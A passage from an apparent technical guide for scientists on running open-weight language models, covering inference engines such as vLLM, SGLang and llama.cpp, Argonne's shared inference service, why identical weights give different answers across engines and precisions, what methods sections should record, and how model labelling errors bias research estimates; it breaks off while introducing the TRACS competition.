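oᵢ = aᵢ₁v₁ + aᵢ₂v₂ + … + aᵢᵢvᵢ

Here vⱼ is the value of token j, aᵢⱼ is its share, and oᵢ is the result for token i. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the answer grows, so the engine stores them in a KV cache. Without it, the engine would recalculate them all for every new token.

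The prompt phase uses a graphics processor efficiently because the engine has all the tokens in advance and can process them in parallel. The generation phase is much less efficient because the processor has to read all the weights to do a fairly small calculation for each new token, so it spends most of its time waiting for memory. Engines therefore batch many requests, so that each pass through the weights produces a token for every request.

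Suppose a batch has four requests, whose answers will be 50, 100, 200 and 1,000 tokens long. If the engine keeps the batch together until the longest answer is done, it runs 1,000 steps with four places each, and only 1,350 of the 4,000 places produce a needed token. In continuous batching, the engine revises the batch after every step. The first request leaves after step 50, and a waiting one takes its place at step 51. Continuous batching is older than vLLM, but it works well only if the engine can fit many requests into memory.

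### How much memory the requests need

The cache needs this much memory for each token:

2 × number of layers × length of each key or value × bytes per number

The 2 is there because the engine stores both a key and a value. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced vLLM, gives this calculation for OPT-13B, an older model from Meta. OPT-13B has 40 layers and vectors of 5,120 numbers, so each token takes about 0.8 megabytes.

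Llama 3.1 70B, the backbone of AstroSage-70B, has 80 layers. Its internal vectors are 8,192 numbers long, but its keys and values each take only 1,024 numbers per layer, because several parallel parts of the attention calculation share them. At two bytes per number, the keys and values take 2 × 80 × 1,024 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token.

| Llama 3.1 70B at 16 bits | Memory |
|---|---|
| Weights | 140 GB |
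| Cache for one token | 0.33 MB |
| Cache for one request of 8,192 tokens | 2.7 GB |
| Cache for 100 such requests at once | about 270 GB |

With a hundred long requests, the cache takes nearly twice as much memory as the model. A server with eight 40-gigabyte processors has 320 gigabytes. The model's weights take up 140, and the remaining 180 can hold the cache for at most 67 requests of this length. The limit is somewhat lower in practice because the engine also needs working space.

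Quantizing the weights to 4 bits shrinks them to 35 gigabytes, but the cache, which holds the results of calculations, normally stays at 16 bits. A single 80-gigabyte processor could hold the compressed model and the cache for about 16 requests of 8,192 tokens, which is plenty for a small research group but not enough for a whole university.

### Paged memory in vLLM

Before vLLM, engines kept each request's cache in one unbroken stretch of memory. Because the length of an answer isn't known in advance, they reserved enough for the longest one allowed. Kwon and colleagues measured several such systems and found that only 20% to 38% of the cache memory held actual tokens. The rest was reserved space that most answers never filled, or gaps between requests that were too small to use.

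Their solution comes from operating systems, which give a program memory in small pages scattered around the machine. vLLM divides the cache memory into blocks of equal size and keeps a table for each request that lists its blocks in order. With blocks of four tokens, a request of seven tokens goes like this:

1. vLLM takes any two free blocks, say numbers 7 and 1. It stores the first four tokens' keys and values in block 7 and the other three in block 1, which leaves one slot free.
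2. The next token's keys and values go into the free slot.
3. Both blocks are now full, so for the token after that vLLM takes another free block, say number 3, and adds it to the table.
4. When the answer is complete, vLLM frees all three blocks for other requests.

A request can waste only the unfilled part of its last memory block. With 16-token blocks, that is at most 15 token slots, or about 5 megabytes on Llama 3.1 70B.

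If memory runs out anyway, vLLM pauses the requests that arrived last and either moves their caches to the computer's main memory or deletes them and recalculates them later. Recalculating is fairly quick because the engine can process the question and the unfinished answer together as one long prompt.

Several requests can also share blocks. Suppose a group sends the same 2,000 tokens of instructions and examples with each of 100,000 abstracts. If the engine stores that part once and reuses it, it avoids processing 200 million tokens, and each request in the batch needs 0.66 gigabytes less memory. This works only if the shared text comes first, because an abstract placed before the instructions changes every key and value after it.

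Kwon and colleagues tested vLLM on models with 13 to 175 billion weights, using request lengths from real chatbot conversations. It handled two to four times as many requests as the best earlier systems at the same speed per request, with bigger gains for longer texts and larger models.

But paging requires programmers to rewrite the attention code so that it can read scattered blocks, as Prabhu, Nayak and colleagues (2024) note in *vAttention*. They were proposing a rival design, and found vLLM's paged code up to 2.8 times slower than FlashAttention-2, a leading unpaged version. Adding paging to FlashAttention-2 made it up to 37% slower in the prompt phase and up to 12% slower in generation. The exact figures are probably out of date, because programmers have since rewritten much of vLLM. The extra programming is still necessary, which matters for anyone with an unusual model.

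### Which engine a laboratory uses

vLLM and SGLang are meant for servers that handle many requests at once, such as a shared assistant for a department or a job that reads a whole archive. Both accept requests in the format of OpenAI's API, so a script written for a closed model often needs only a new address and model name.

SGLang keeps the caches of recent requests and reuses them when a new request begins with the same text, which helps with long conversations and agents. Its developers have reported up to 3.1 times vLLM's throughput on some models, but both engines change quickly, and vLLM now reuses caches for shared text too. A group with a large job should time both on a sample of its own requests.

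llama.cpp suits one person with one machine. Georgi Gerganov released it in March 2023 to run a 4-bit model on a MacBook, with a note that it "was hacked in an evening", as Willison (2026), in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*, recalls. It now runs on Apple, AMD, Intel and Nvidia chips, including ordinary processors with no graphics card. Ollama, LM Studio and Jan are easier to install and use the llama.cpp engine underneath, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers now runs llama.cpp quants* (2026). In 4 bits, the weights of an 8-billion-weight model such as AstroSage-8B take about 4 gigabytes, which fits on most laptops. AstroSage-70B needs a well-equipped workstation.

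Many groups will probably want to use Ollama to try out instructions on a few abstracts and vLLM for the full run. They should check the results again after switching, because the same model can give different answers on different engines.

### When an engine does not support a model

An engine has separate code for each architecture it can run. When it loads a model, it reads the architecture's name from one of the model's small files and looks for the matching code. vLLM supports more than 500 architectures, according to Analytics India Magazine.

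Most of the tools in the earlier sections run on public inference engines without trouble. Continued pretraining, fine-tuning and merging change the weights but not the arrangement of the layers, so an engine can run AstroSage-70B with its ordinary Llama code and ether0 with its ordinary Mistral code. A LoRA correction also needs no special code once the group has added it to the original weights.

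The model that reads star spectra is different. It has an encoder and a small adapter in front of a Llama model, and no engine has code for that combination. A group in this position has several options:

- It can run the model with Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library, in which many researchers build their models anyway. This is the easiest way and often the slowest with many requests.
- It can run the encoder and adapter in its own program and pass the resulting vectors to the engine. vLLM has an option to accept vectors in place of tokens. The language model then runs at full speed, but the group has to maintain two connected programs.
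- It can write the missing code for the engine. To get the full benefit, the code has to read paged memory and split the model across several processors, which most chemists and astronomers have never done. Engine updates can also break it.
- It can use a more general server. Argonne National Laboratory in the United States serves seven particle-physics models through Triton, Nvidia's general-purpose model server, as a separate part of its inference service.

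llama.cpp has the same limitation, since somebody has to write each new architecture into it, and the user has to convert the model to its GGUF file format. The llama.cpp team and Hugging Face plan a "single-click" connection between the two libraries, so that a model defined in Transformers would also run in llama.cpp. Willison thinks this could make new models work there from the day of release. It would help scientists with unusual models only if the connection also covers architectures that nobody else uses.

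### Argonne's shared service

Running an engine takes a suitable machine and someone to look after it, so some institutions run one shared service. Argonne has the best-documented one for scientists. Tanikanti, Côté and colleagues (2025) describe in *FIRST* how they built it on Sophia, a cluster of 24 nodes (separate computers) with eight graphics processors each.

Chatbots are harder to offer at supercomputing centres than on commercial clouds, because supercomputers run jobs from a queue. A scheduler starts each job when enough nodes are free. That works for an overnight simulation, but few people will wait in a queue for a chatbot's answer.

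With FIRST, a researcher logs in with an existing institutional account through Globus, an identity and data service that many universities use. The researcher's program gets a digital pass, valid for 48 hours, and sends requests to a gateway, a web server outside the cluster. The gateway checks that the pass is valid and that the researcher may use the model, then logs the request and forwards it through Globus Compute, a service that runs approved functions on remote machines.

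If the model is already loaded, vLLM responds at once. If not, the software submits a job to the cluster's scheduler, waits for free nodes and loads the weights. A model with 8 billion weights loads fairly quickly, but one with 405 billion needs 800 gigabytes or more, spread over several nodes, and takes much longer. Users can look up whether a model is running, starting or still in the queue. A model stays loaded for two hours after its last request, so anyone who uses it in that time doesn't have to wait for it to load.

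Tanikanti and colleagues compared using the service with sending requests straight to vLLM, running Llama 3.3 70B on one node. In the heavy test, the test program sent 1,000 requests as fast as it could.

| | Straight to vLLM | Through FIRST |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait, one request per second | 3.0 s | 9.2 s |
| Median wait, heavy load | 80.2 s | 46.9 s |
| Requests completed per second, heavy load | 5.8 | 9.2 |
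| Output tokens per second, heavy load | 1,054 | 1,677 |

The gateway adds about six seconds when traffic is light, which a person chatting with the model would notice, but it makes the service faster under heavy load. Tanikanti and colleagues explain that vLLM's own web server handled large numbers of simultaneous requests poorly, and the gateway held requests back until the engine was ready. They used vLLM 0.8.2, so the advantage may have shrunk as vLLM improved.

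To run a very large number of requests, a researcher can submit them in a file, one per line. The service runs the file as a separate job, which loads its own copy of the model and skips the web server. In a test with 1,000 requests, this batch mode produced 2,117 tokens per second. This is 26% higher than the 1,677 in the table, but the two tests are not directly comparable because answers averaged about 870 tokens in the batch test and 180 in the other.

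Between July 2024 and the spring of 2025, the service processed 8.7 million requests from 76 users and generated more than 10 billion tokens. Just 49 batch jobs accounted for 4.6 million of the requests and 6.2 billion of the tokens. One team sent more than 50,000 requests to compare fifteen models, and another built a chatbot that searches the supercomputer's manuals.

Ten billion tokens in ten months is about 380 per second on average, less than a quarter of what one node produced in the heavy test, so speed was probably not the main limit on the service. The nodes have to keep many different models loaded for people who may not use them, which is also why idle models shut down after two hours.

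Privacy is one of the main reasons for running such a service. In the 2025 design, the models run at Argonne, but requests and answers pass through Globus Compute, which is hosted on Amazon's cloud, so a group with patient records would want to ask about that step. Salim's August 2026 slides, *ALCF Inference Service*, show that requests to two newer clusters, Metis and Minerva, go directly from the gateway to the machines.

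Argonne announced the service publicly in May 2026, as Collins (2026), in *ALCF launches first large-scale AI inference service for open science*, reports. It is also open to people at twelve Department of Energy laboratories who work on projects of the Genesis Mission, the US government's programme for AI in science, according to Globus' *New AI Inference Service Now Ready for Science at Argonne*. By August it had four clusters:

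| Cluster | Nodes for inference | Processors per node |
|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 10 | 8 Nvidia A100, 40 GB each |
| Metis | 6 | 16 SambaNova SN40L |
| Minerva | 8 | 8 Nvidia B200, 180 GB each |
| Tara | 672 | 4 Nvidia GH200, 96 GB each |

A model with 405 billion weights needs at least three Sophia nodes but fits on one Minerva node, which has 1,440 gigabytes of graphics memory. The catalogue now includes AstroSage-70B and GenSLM, a family of models for genomes. An astronomer with an Argonne account can therefore use AstroSage without owning a graphics card. Only some models are always loaded, and the others may take a while to start.

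### University services

Universities have similar machines and queues. *Automated Dynamic AI Inference Scaling on HPC-Infrastructure* (Trappen, Keßler and colleagues, 2025) describes a service that the University of Cologne and Ruhr University Bochum built on RAMSES, a supercomputer in Cologne. It combines vLLM with Slurm, a common job scheduler, and Kubernetes, which starts and stops programs across many machines as demand changes. In a first test with 100, 500 and 1,000 simultaneous requests, the added software delayed answers by about half a second. The delay at Argonne was six seconds under light load. Although the set-ups differed, the gap suggests that most of Argonne's delay came from its design, which placed a remote service between the gateway and the cluster.

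Streaming, in which words appear on the screen as the model produces them, is harder on these systems than on a commercial chatbot because a cluster job normally returns its results when it finishes. *STREAM* (2026), from the University of Illinois Chicago, describes software that sends tokens to users while the job is still running. Salim says Argonne is working on better streaming because an agent may run so long that the connection times out before the full answer arrives.

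### Who maintains the engines

Many inference engines don't get the constant work they need. In January 2026, Pape and colleagues counted 200 engines, including commercial services, and found that 44 had gone six months without a change to their main code. Of those, 43 were among the 121 engines that users run on their own machines. More than a third of the self-hosted engines were therefore inactive, even though the survey left out open-source projects with fewer than 100 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Pape and colleagues conclude that the upkeep is too much for individual developers, though some of the projects may have been experiments that their developers never meant to continue. A laboratory choosing an engine should check its recent activity first, because an abandoned engine won't support new models and nobody will fix its security flaws.

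Inferact is a company that grew out of vLLM. Its founders write in *Inferact Launched* (Mo, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) that the work keeps increasing because new model architectures and new kinds of chips keep appearing, and each kind of chip is programmed differently. Inferact sells a solution to this problem, but vLLM's own records support the claim. *Release v0.28.0* alone contains 584 changes from 270 people, 76 of them new to the project.

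vLLM began in 2023 at the University of California, Berkeley. SiliconANGLE's *Inferact launches with $150M in funding to commercialize vLLM* (2026) reports that the company raised its money at a valuation of $800 million, with Andreessen Horowitz and Lightspeed as the main investors. The founders say they will keep improving the free version, and they also seem to be planning a paid service. Other companies contribute as well. Engineers from Inferact, Nvidia and Alibaba Cloud presented their work on vLLM at the event that Simpson (2026), in *vLLM Singapore Meetup*, describes. The PyTorch Foundation, which looks after several widely used AI programs, lists vLLM as one of its projects, so Inferact is not its only home.

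SGLang similarly started at LMSys, a nonprofit organisation founded by university researchers, and its creators now run a company called RadixArk. The company raised $100 million at a valuation of $400 million. Its investors include AMD and Nvidia's venture capital arm, and both chipmakers have an interest in engines that run well on their chips.

This money helps scientists who use popular models, since the engines quickly support those, but it does much less for a group whose model has an unusual architecture. The first highlight of vLLM's version 0.28.0 is faster performance for Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models, and investors have little reason to pay for code that runs a spectrum encoder. Both engines are open source, so a university could add such code itself if it can find someone to maintain it.

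llama.cpp took a different route. Its founding team joined Hugging Face in February 2026, and Willison is optimistic because Hugging Face has looked after Transformers well. In November the team released version 1.0.0. From then on, a change that could break other programs built on llama.cpp will come with a new major version number, as Daws (2026), in *Llama.cpp promises stable API with major version rules*, explains. A scientist who maintains a tool on top of llama.cpp can now see from the number whether an update is likely to break it. The promise covers the way programs connect to the engine, so a minor update could still change the text that a model produces.

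## Why the same weights give different answers

Two laboratories that give the same weights the same question often get different answers, even with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. This happens because the arithmetic rounds off differently depending on the engine, the hardware and how busy the server is. The effect on test scores is usually a few points or less. A few engine settings matter much more, and many users don't know they exist.

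### Rounding depends on the order of addition

A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds off the rest. In double precision, the usual format for scientific computing, the numbers just above 10¹⁶ are 2 apart, so adding 1 to 10¹⁶ changes nothing:

(10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ = 0

1 + (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) = 1

Most language models run in one of two low-precision 16-bit formats, float16 or bfloat16. Bfloat16 covers a wider range of values but has fewer significant digits.

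| Format | Bits per number | Gap between 1 and the next number |
|---|---|---|
| float32 | 32 | 0.00000012 |
| float16 | 16 | 0.00098 |
| bfloat16 | 16 | 0.0078 |

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16. The true sum is 1.0043, but the next number bfloat16 can represent after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first rounds down to 1, and so does then adding 0.0027, so the total is 1.

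A model adds up thousands of products for almost every number it calculates. The order of the additions depends on the kernel, the small program that does a piece of arithmetic on the graphics processor. A kernel splits a long sum into pieces, adds up the pieces in parallel and combines the results. The split depends on the shape of the data, which includes the number of requests in the batch.

Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argued in 2025 that the main cause is changes in how the server batches requests, rather than parallel threads finishing in a different order each time, as people often assume. A busy server groups each request with whatever else has arrived, and the model's numbers can change with the batch. Given the same batch, the computation returns the same numbers every time, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) also explains. According to the passage that Willison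 (2025) quotes, a typical pass through a model contains almost no additions whose result depends on which thread finishes first. A forum summary of the company's post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports that 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different answers.

The order of the additions also depends on which kernels the engine chooses, the type and number of processors, and whether the engine reuses cached keys and values from an earlier request.

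### How a rounding error changes the text

Most rounding errors don't change which token the model picks, because the most probable token is usually far ahead of the second. They can change it when the two are nearly tied. In one run that Yuan and colleagues examined, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so it wrote "know". In another run on the same question, "have" was ahead, 46.65% to 46.64%.

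These numbers reflect how coarse the bfloat16 format is. A model first gives each token a score, and the ratio of two tokens' probabilities is e raised to the difference between their scores. In bfloat16, a score between 16 and 32 can only be a multiple of 0.125. The ratio of 49.75 to 43.91 is 1.133, which is e^0.125, so the two scores were probably one step apart in the first run and tied, or almost tied, in the second.

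Exact ties between the top two tokens are fairly common. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran a small model on 100 school maths problems in both bfloat16 and float16. The answers differed on 59 problems, and in 30 of those the top two tokens had identical bfloat16 scores at the point where the answers split.

After a flip, the model predicts every later token from a different text, so the rest of the answer can go anywhere. Long answers are much more exposed. Suppose each token has a 0.05% chance of flipping. An answer of n tokens then stays identical with probability 0.9995ⁿ:

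| Length of answer | Chance that it stays identical |
|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 90% |
| 2,000 tokens | 37% |
| 20,000 tokens | 0.005% |

Reasoning models can reach the last of these lengths. Real flips cluster at near-ties, so the calculation is only a rough guide.

The pattern can also look arbitrary. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports sending one prompt to Qwen3-8B in vLLM alone, then in batches of 8, 32 and 128 copies, and finally among 127 other prompts. Only the batch of 8 gave a different answer, starting at token 58.

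Outputs that differ in wording often give the same result. Du and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B write programs in both 16-bit formats. Only 26% of the programs were identical, but in 98% of cases both versions passed the tests or both failed. Agreement was lower on school maths, where 19% of the model's answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse.

Tasks with short answers vary least between runs. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), researchers repeatedly ran the same instruction on vLLM servers under varying load. In two text classification tasks, at most 1.5% of the items changed between right and wrong from one run to another, compared with up to 9.8% of the maths problems. Accuracy on the maths problems ranged from 61.0% to 64.3%. A scientist who uses a model to sort abstracts into categories will therefore see much less variation than one who asks it for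 worked solutions.

### One model on several engines

Pape and colleagues measured how much the choice of engine matters. They ran five open-weight models on vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, Ollama and LMDeploy, and used the Transformers library as the reference. They kept everything else the same, using float16 weights, one Nvidia H100 processor, greedy decoding and the same chat template. They sent one request at a time so that batching could not affect the results, and repeated every configuration with twelve random seeds.

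The four tests were GSM8K (school maths), GPQA (graduate-level science), SimpleQA (short factual questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming). The table shows the gap in points between the best and worst of the six programs.

| Model | GSM8K | GPQA | SimpleQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.4 | 4.1 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.2 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.1 | 5.3 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
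| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 16.6 | 8.6 | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 0.4 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 5.7 |

The gap was largest for DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, a small reasoning model, on GSM8K. The model scored 78.5% on Transformers and within 0.3 points of that on vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, but only 73.5% on LMDeploy and 61.9% on Ollama. The final answer on Ollama differed from the reference on more than 360 of the 1,319 problems (27%).

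Most of the gaps are much smaller, at about four points or less in 13 of the 20 cases. GPQA has only 198 questions, so four points there is eight questions. Ollama scored lowest in all three cases where the gap was above six points. The choice of engine also rarely changed how the models ranked. Pape and colleagues found that the five models kept the order they had on Transformers in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and test. The exception was a near-tie on GPQA, where Qwen3 4B led the DeepSeek model by 2.5 points on Transformers and trailed it by half a point on LMDeploy.

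The models in this study were mostly far apart in score, though, so their order was easy to preserve. A group that compares its adapted model with the backbone is often looking for a gain of a few points, which is about the typical gap between engines. It should run both models on the same engine with the same settings instead of taking the backbone's score from another paper.

### Defaults that users can correct

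Pape and colleagues switched off one feature at a time to find what caused the different answers. They distinguished engine defaults, which users can correct, from numerical drift, which users mostly can't.

The first harmful default was an extra start-of-text token. Ollama added this token to every prompt, even with the setting that should leave prompts unchanged, although the template already included it. LMDeploy did the same for the DeepSeek model. Removing the extra token raised the GSM8K score of Llama 3.1 8B on Ollama from 74.3% to 82.6%, close to the reference score of 84.2%. On LMDeploy, it raised the DeepSeek model's score from 73.5% to 78.2%, practically level with its reference score.

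Ollama also applied a repetition penalty of 1.1 by default, to stop models from repeating themselves. The penalty divides a recently used token's score by 1.1 if the score is positive. A score of 22 becomes 20, which makes the token about seven times less probable relative to the others. A maths solution has to repeat its numbers and symbols, so the penalty probably makes the model less likely to choose correct tokens. Turning it off raised the DeepSeek model's result from 61.9% to 73.5%.

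Removing the extra marker alone raised the same model to 69.2%. The two gains sum to more than the gap to the reference, so they probably overlap. Pape and colleagues do not report a run with both corrections. They tested Ollama 0.13.5, and other versions may have different defaults.

Neither problem produces an error message, so a chemist who finds a reasoning model poor at stoichiometry on Ollama could easily blame the model.

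### Drift that remains

After these corrections, the engines still gave slightly different numbers. Pape and colleagues compared the calculations layer by layer and found no single layer at fault. Small differences built up from one layer to the next until a token flipped. They identified several sources:

- **Prefix caching.** Reusing the cache for text that requests share changes how the engine splits up the sums. Turning this off changed the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by +3.5 points on Ollama, +0.5 on vLLM and −0.5 on llama.cpp.
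- **Ties.** When two tokens have exactly the same score, PyTorch takes the one with the lower number in the token list. LMDeploy takes whichever one a parallel search happens to return. Changing LMDeploy to follow PyTorch's rule lowered the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by 3.5 points but changed most other scores little or not at all.
- **Recorded operations.** vLLM and SGLang save time by replaying recorded sequences of processor commands. Turning this off moved GPQA scores by up to 1.5 points.
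- **Intermediate precision.** llama.cpp and Ollama add up matrix products in float32 even when the weights are in float16.

None of these features consistently raised or lowered scores, as one would expect of rounding errors. Some changed individual answers without changing the total score. That matters more for a table of extracted data than for a benchmark, because errors that cancel out in a total still affect someone who looks up a single row.

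### More precise arithmetic

Yuan and colleagues studied hardware and precision within a single engine, vLLM. They used twelve set-ups that combined two types of Nvidia processor, two or four processors, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. They ran four models in three number formats, again with greedy decoding. For the same DeepSeek model, the standard deviation of accuracy across the twelve set-ups, in points, was:

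| Test | bfloat16 | float16 | float32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30 competition problems) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| MATH500 (500 maths problems) | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| LiveCodeBench, easy problems | 1.67 | 1.28 | 0.37 |

The 9.15 points on AIME amount to about three problems, since each problem is worth 3.3 points. MATH500 is a better guide to the usual effect. In bfloat16, more than 90% of its answers differed somewhere between set-ups, but the score varied by only about a point. In float32, only 2.2% of the answers differed.

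Float32 is therefore the simplest way to get nearly repeatable output, but it doubles the memory and running time. A 70-billion-weight model would need 280 gigabytes for its weights alone. As a compromise, Yuan and colleagues offer LayerCast, a vLLM patch that stores the weights in 16 bits and converts each one to float32 just before using it. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of answers differed, and it used 34% less memory than float32. They recommend float32 for anyone who runs a test only once with greedy decoding. For groups with enough computing time, they instead recommend sampling at random several times and reporting the average with error bars.

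### Quantized weights

Quantization changes the weights, so a quantized model differs slightly from the original. In llama.cpp's simplest 4-bit format, each block of 32 weights shares one scale, and the file stores each weight as a whole number from −8 to 7. If the scale is 0.01, a weight of 0.034 becomes 3, and llama.cpp calculates with 0.030.

Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, measured how compressing Llama 3.1 8B affects its test scores. The 16-bit file is about 15 gigabytes. The smallest 3-bit version is 77% smaller, and its score on the GSM8K math test fell from 77.6% to 68.3%. On a test that asks for the most sensible ending to a short passage, it lost only 0.6 points. The largest 3-bit version, 73% smaller than the original, lost 3.6 points on GSM8K and none on following instructions. As with rounding, the loss is greatest where the model has to get many steps right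 in a row. A group should test the exact compressed file it plans to use on its own task, because an average across tests can hide losses this large.

Quantization can also make answers less repeatable. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this with 80 multi-step tasks in which a model calls software tools. With greedy decoding, one request at a time and prefix caching off, repeated runs matched in every token and every reported probability. With caching on, Qwen2.5-7B in llama.cpp diverged from the uncached run in 37% of the tasks at 16 bits and 83% at 4 bits.

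Near-ties became only slightly more common with the compressed weights. The difference seems to come mainly from llama.cpp's code for calculating with compressed numbers, because it largely disappeared when the researchers ran the 4-bit weights through the 16-bit code. On a separate set of maths problems, some answers got better and others worse, with no net change in accuracy.

llama.cpp keeps a second cache, which stores whole conversations and is on by default, so an answer can depend on what the server processed earlier. In the study, restoring the cache to the same state made each run repeat exactly. A group that needs to rerun a job on llama.cpp can turn both caches off, though the job will run somewhat slower.

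### Engines that repeat exactly

Thinking Machines Lab addressed the batch problem by rewriting the kernels to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. vLLM and SGLang now have optional modes built on this idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports 50 trials, in varying batches, of prompts that began with the same long text. The normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs for a prompt, while the deterministic mode always produced one. The deterministic mode was 34% slower on average, so a ten-hour job would take more than thirteen hours.

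According to vLLM's *Reproducibility* page, results repeat only on the same hardware and the same version of vLLM. Its *Batch Invariance* page describes the batch-invariant mode as a beta version and lists the models that the developers have tested. The list includes Llama 3.1, which AstroSage is built on, but not Mistral-Small, which ether0 is built on, though Mistral-Small may work anyway.

Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested these modes against a strict definition. They call an engine deterministic if, for a fixed model and set-up, the same prompt and random seed always give bit-for-bit identical scores for every possible next token, however the engine batches requests, splits up a long prompt or reuses its cache. They also checked whether the engine gets the same scores when it reads a text in one go as when it generates it token by token. The table shows how many of the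 784 comparisons for each engine and model matched.

| Engine and mode | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 282 | 78 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FlashAttention-3 kernels | 784 | 209 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton kernels | 784 | 447 |
| SGLang, default | 269 | 130 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FlashAttention-3 kernels | 784 | 291 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton kernels | 402 | 338 |
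| Vosti | 784 | 784 |

The special modes worked well for Llama, except in SGLang with Triton kernels, but failed for Gemma. Gemma is not on vLLM's list in this version, so it is worth checking the list first. A mismatch in this test means only that some score differed slightly, which usually would not change the token.

Qin and colleagues built their own engine, Vosti, which chooses its kernels once at startup and never changes them in response to load. It reuses cached values only when the preceding tokens are exactly the same. A computer-checked proof covers the scheduling and the cache, and a separate program checks that the kernels give the same result for one request as for a batch. Its results matched in a total of 5,488 comparisons across seven Llama and Gemma models.

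Vosti gives up some speed to make answers repeatable. It generated text 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but it processed prompts more slowly than either vLLM or SGLang. In a simulated session with long conversations, it took longer than SGLang's deterministic mode and both engines' default modes. Vosti is therefore poorly suited to reading an archive, which is mostly prompt processing.

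It also runs on only one processor. AstroSage-70B in 16 bits would fill the 140 gigabytes of the H200 processor used in the tests, leaving no room for the cache. The guarantee does not extend to other hardware. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes the same limit for the batch-invariant kernels. The guarantee also does not cover correctness, since, as Qin and colleagues note, an engine that always returned zeros would be perfectly deterministic.

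### What a methods section should record

Most groups cannot get exactly the same output on another laboratory's machines, so readers need to know how the researchers ran the model. Papers often leave this out. Pape and colleagues collected more than 35,000 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2023 and 2025 and used a language model to find the 9,018 whose authors had run open-weight models. Of the 2,257 with no link to any code, only 36% named the engine that ran the model. About a third of the papers with a working code repository on GitHub had no file listing the software the code needs. Nobody seems to have done a similar count for astronomy or chemistry.

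Most of the following list comes from their recommendations, with some details that the experiments above suggest:

- The engine and its version number, ideally with a file that recreates the whole software environment.
- The exact weights, including the number format. "4-bit" is too vague, because llama.cpp alone has several 4-bit formats.
- The type and number of processors.
- All the decoding settings, including those left at their defaults: temperature, random seed, length limit and repetition penalty.
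- The chat template and which program applied it. Publishing the exact tokens of one request would let a reader spot an extra start marker.
- The number of simultaneous requests, and whether prefix caching and any deterministic mode were on.
- The result for each item as well as the average, so that others can see which answers changed.

Groups that use an open-weight model through a hosting company can't fill in most of this list, but they can record the provider, the model's full name, the date and every setting they sent. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), gpt-oss-120b received the same prompts through two hosted services with greedy decoding and reached the same verdict on only 217 of 279 cases. Of the cases that switched between a definite verdict and "conflicting", 28 moved one way and 5 the other. Rounding errors should push about equally in both directions, so the two services probably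 ran the model with different settings.

A group can measure its own variation by running just a few hundred items twice and reporting how many answers changed. The second run won't reveal a mistake that the engine makes every time, such as a doubled start marker, but running the same items through Transformers as well probably would.

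## When a model's output becomes research data

An inference engine that reproduces its output exactly also reproduces the model's mistakes. This matters most when a group runs a model on thousands of documents and then analyses the answers as data. An astronomer might use a model to sort 50,000 abstracts by type of study and plot the shares over time. A chemist might use one to copy reaction temperatures from methods sections into a table. Nobody reads most of the documents, so the model's errors end up in the analysis.

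### Why high accuracy is not enough

Suppose a group wants to know what share of 50,000 astronomy abstracts report new observations, as opposed to theory or simulation. Its model labels 90% of the abstracts correctly, wrongly marks 8% as observational, and misses 2% that are observational. The errors only partly cancel, so the group's estimate is six percentage points too high, or 30% if the true share is 24%.

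The usual margin of error doesn't reveal the problem:

1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 50,000) = 0.004

The group would report 30%, plus or minus 0.4 percentage points. With 5 million abstracts, the margin would shrink to 0.04 points, but the estimate would still be six points too high.

A model's errors can bias its estimate of how common a feature is, even if the model is equally accurate on documents with and without that feature. Suppose 2% of papers use a rare instrument, and the model misclassifies 5% of the papers that use it and 5% of those that don't. The model correctly marks 1.9% of all papers as using the instrument and wrongly marks another 4.9%, so it reports 6.8%, more than three times the true share.

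A model's errors can also distort comparisons. Suppose 25% of papers are observational in both the 1990s and the 2010s, and the model correctly labels 95% of them in each decade. It also wrongly labels some other papers as observational, 5% of those from the 1990s and 10% of those from the 2010s, perhaps because newer theory papers discuss survey data more. The measured shares are then 27.5% and 31.3%. With 5,000 abstracts per decade, that difference is about four standard errors, so it would look like a real increase.

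In *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), treating a model's predictions on real galaxy data as true measurements gave an average that was 0.043 too low and confidence intervals that never contained the true value.

### A small encoder against an open-weight GPT model

Observatories keep lists of the papers that use their data, partly to show what a telescope has contributed to science. Librarians compile these lists by reading papers, and the number of papers keeps growing. In 2025 a workshop on AI for scientific publications turned the job into a competition called TRACS. Each entry pairs a paper with a candidate telescope. A system has to say whether the telescope is Hubble, Chandra, James Webb or none of these, and then give yes-or-no answers on four labels:

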